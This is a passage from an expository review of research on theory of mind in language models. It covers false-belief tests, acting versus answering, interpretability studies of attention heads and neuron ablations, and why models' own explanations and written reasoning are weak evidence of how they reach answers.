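A score of 15% can't come from guessing. GPT-4o consistently calls Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she knew what the reader knows. This may be partly because the information is in writing. Hu and colleagues note that people watching a scene can choose what to attend to, whereas a written story makes every detail seem relevant. A reader who is told about mould in the first sentence may expect it to affect what happens next. But this can't fully explain the score, because people read the same sentences and, according to Gu and colleagues, answer the three questions more consistently.

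Reminding a model of its own answer about Mary's awareness raised accuracy on the behaviour question from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the judgment question, Claude rose to 84.1%, but GPT-4o only to 42.2%. Claude could evidently use the belief when reminded of it but had failed to recall it unprompted, while GPT-4o's errors had some other cause as well.

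Several studies ask respondents to change a belief or act on one. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a task called *MindGames*, which requires persuasion over several steps. In Slater and colleagues' reversed Sally-Anne task, respondents can only move characters and objects, so they cannot persuade through conversation. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people, though its success varied more than theirs with the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding.

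Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions to compare answering with acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false beliefs were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. With that drop in odds, a model that passed 80% of the question sets would succeed at about 35% of the corresponding tasks. Acting is harder partly because the model has to meet every goal at once, whereas it can answer questions one by one. For GPT-5, the difference between acting and answering was too small to establish. The gap that Riemer and colleagues describe may therefore be closing on simple tasks, although GPT-5's SimpleToM scores show that it remains on others.

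*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) made models players in the story. Characters enter and leave a room while others put objects in containers, and then the game names one character who must say what a container holds. The player can tell someone something or ask for information, losing half a point either way, or pass and lose nothing. The right move depends on who knows what and who is on the player's team. If a teammate left before someone swapped a ball for a banana, the player should tell the teammate. If an opponent left before the swap, the player should keep quiet or lie.

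Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. When the models had to act without writing anything first, those older than GPT-5 performed at chance on every task. Some newer ones matched people at keeping track of what others knew, but none did clearly better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both.

The striking result about self-knowledge may have a simpler explanation. The story describes a swap that a teammate misses, but it can't describe what happens after the player leaves the room. In the player's case, the model has to realise that something might have changed even though the text doesn't mention a change, which is a different task from modelling oneself. A fairer comparison would have a teammate leave while others stay behind, without saying what the others did.

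Another of Ackerman's findings is better evidence about how models reach their answers. For models that answered without reasoning, adding irrelevant events to the story had small and inconsistent effects, while adding more changes in what a character knew made them less accurate. We would expect this difference if a model keeps track of what each character knows, but there is no obvious reason to expect it if the model only matches the general outline of a story.

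### What happens inside the model

Researchers can often decode information about beliefs from a model's internal activity, as Jamali and colleagues did in 2023. Decoding alone is weak evidence that the model uses this information because, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, a network can contain information that contributes almost nothing to its output. Researchers get better evidence by changing the activity and checking whether the model's answers change.

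In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They intervened on its attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the one the model is processing. Qwen has 1,920 of them in 48 layers. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane, with or without her seeing. Sahin and colleagues took one head's output from the version where she sees the move, put it into the version where she doesn't, and measured how far the answer shifted. They repeated this for every head, which showed which ones mattered.

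The heads fell into two largely separate groups. Those in layers 29 to 35 respond to whether Alice's belief is out of date, and those in layers 36 to 46 retrieve the location. When both the state of her belief and the correct answer changed, the sum of the two separate profiles predicted the combined one almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98).

Sahin and colleagues then tested versions that don't involve beliefs. In one, someone photographs the truck before it moves, as in the control that Zaitchik devised for children. In another, a short Python program either copies a list, so that the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, or gives the list a second name, so that any change appears under both names. The profile for out-of-date beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the profile for photographs and 0.87 with the profile for code. So the same heads appear to detect any stored version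 of the world that no longer matches it.

To check that these heads play the same role in each task, the researchers measured how their activity differed between outdated and current photographs, then added that difference while the model read a story about a belief. This shifted the model's answer by 23.2 points of raw score, compared with 20.9 for a difference measured on beliefs and 15.6 for one measured on code. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The belief difference had 68% of the photograph difference's effect on photograph tasks, and 36% of the code difference's effect on code tasks. The tasks therefore share a mechanism, but the model doesn't use it identically in each.

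People may process false beliefs differently from Qwen. In brain-imaging studies, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many researchers take as a sign that part of the brain is specialised for thinking about minds. If they are right, Qwen reaches the same answers as people by a different process, as Ullman suspected of an earlier model. But Qwen isn't just recalling the Sally and Anne story either, since the same attention heads also work on Python. Millière and Rathkopf could reasonably reply that a false belief is an outdated record of the world, so a general detector of outdated records is a sensible way to handle one.

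Such a detector covers only a small part of theory of mind, which also includes working out what Alice wants and why she left. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates with two possible answers each, ran selected analyses on only one other model, and didn't test beliefs about beliefs. They also can't rule out other mechanisms specific to beliefs, because they looked for what the tasks share.

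In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same internal mechanisms to reason about mental states and to handle pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 open models, accuracy on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the researchers also intervened inside 20 of the models. They identified the units (up to 1% of the total) whose activity differed most between stories about mental states and matched control stories. One control story, about an out-of-date bus timetable, was another variation on Zaitchik's photograph test. The researchers then set the activity of those units to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of units that barely distinguished the two kinds of story.

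Switching off the first set lowered accuracy on both mental states and pragmatics, slightly more than switching off the comparison set did, which fits the idea that the two abilities share machinery. But contrary to prediction, the loss on pragmatics was not reliably greater than the loss on basic language. The estimated loss on language tests was 0.13 on the statistical model's scale, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.35. That range includes the losses on mental states (0.25) and pragmatics (0.30), so the study can't show that basic language was spared.

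The choice of stories also mattered. Units found with false-belief stories and economic games had the predicted effects, but units found with stories about irony and deceit, which should be closest to pragmatics, did not. Switching off the units that had the predicted effects also impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow which objects are where. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that understanding minds and understanding speakers may both depend on entity tracking. Together with the attention heads that respond to photographs and code, this result makes a general ability to keep track of information a plausible explanation for much of open models' performance on these tests. Neither study looked inside the strongest closed models, which may work differently.

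### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

A language model can give a plausible explanation of how it reached its answer whether or not the explanation describes what happened. It writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting what should follow the story and its answer, and its training data contain many plausible explanations. Asking the model would be much easier than testing it, but cannot replace testing for this reason.

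When Claude was asked to explain its mistaken answer about Jake's shoe box of toys, it corrected itself, so its second reply did not describe the process that had produced the first. Song and colleagues' grammar tests also suggest that models have little private access to the processes behind their answers.

Reasoning written before the answer deserves more attention, because it is part of the model's input when the model produces the answer. But the story is also in the input, and it can determine the answer directly. In a SimpleToM item, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Asked whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep a safe distance and alert animal control, GPT-4o wrongly chose the second. Told to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a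 snake, and chose the same option. The story gives the neighbour no way of knowing about the snake. We can't tell from the text whether the written steps show how the model made the mistake or justify an answer it would have given anyway.

Gu and colleagues also cite work, including a 2025 study of reasoning models by Chen and colleagues, that found a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. The results from the moral dilemmas with opposite framings are a similar reason for caution, since talk of principles was no more common in the reasoning that made a model consistent.

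Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affects its answer by changing that reason. They can delete the sentence about safety, or replace it with one saying that the neighbour knows nothing about the snake, and let the model finish. If the answer never changes, the sentence probably didn't affect it. The reminder about Mary's awareness was a test of this kind. It showed that a written belief can strongly affect the next answer, but not that the model uses the same belief when nobody writes it down.

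A model's explanations of its answers are still worth collecting because they can reveal that it misread the story or recognised a published experiment. A researcher would want to know either before interpreting a score. A sensible explanation is much less informative, because a model can write one for a right answer it reached in some other way.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Most vignette experiments support claims about models' answers, but many of their titles and abstracts make claims about reasoning. The table lists four claims, the evidence a study would need for each, and the kind of result that researchers most easily mistake for that evidence.

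| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It answers like people | People's answers to the same new items in the same wording, compared story by story and judged against how well people agree with one another | A high score on published stories, or a similar average |
| It weighs factors like people | Stories that vary each factor separately, with effects of similar size in people and the model, and a check that the model can identify each factor | Overall agreement with people's verdicts |
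| It holds a stable value | The same preference across opposite framings, answer formats and settings, and a fitted weight that predicts choices in tasks the researcher didn't use to fit it | A weight fitted to one task, or a questionnaire score |
| It reasons like people | Predictions and inferences that agree with each other and carry over to equivalent tasks, plus interventions inside the model that change its answers as a specific account of human reasoning predicts | Correct answers, human-like mistakes, or a convincing explanation from the model |
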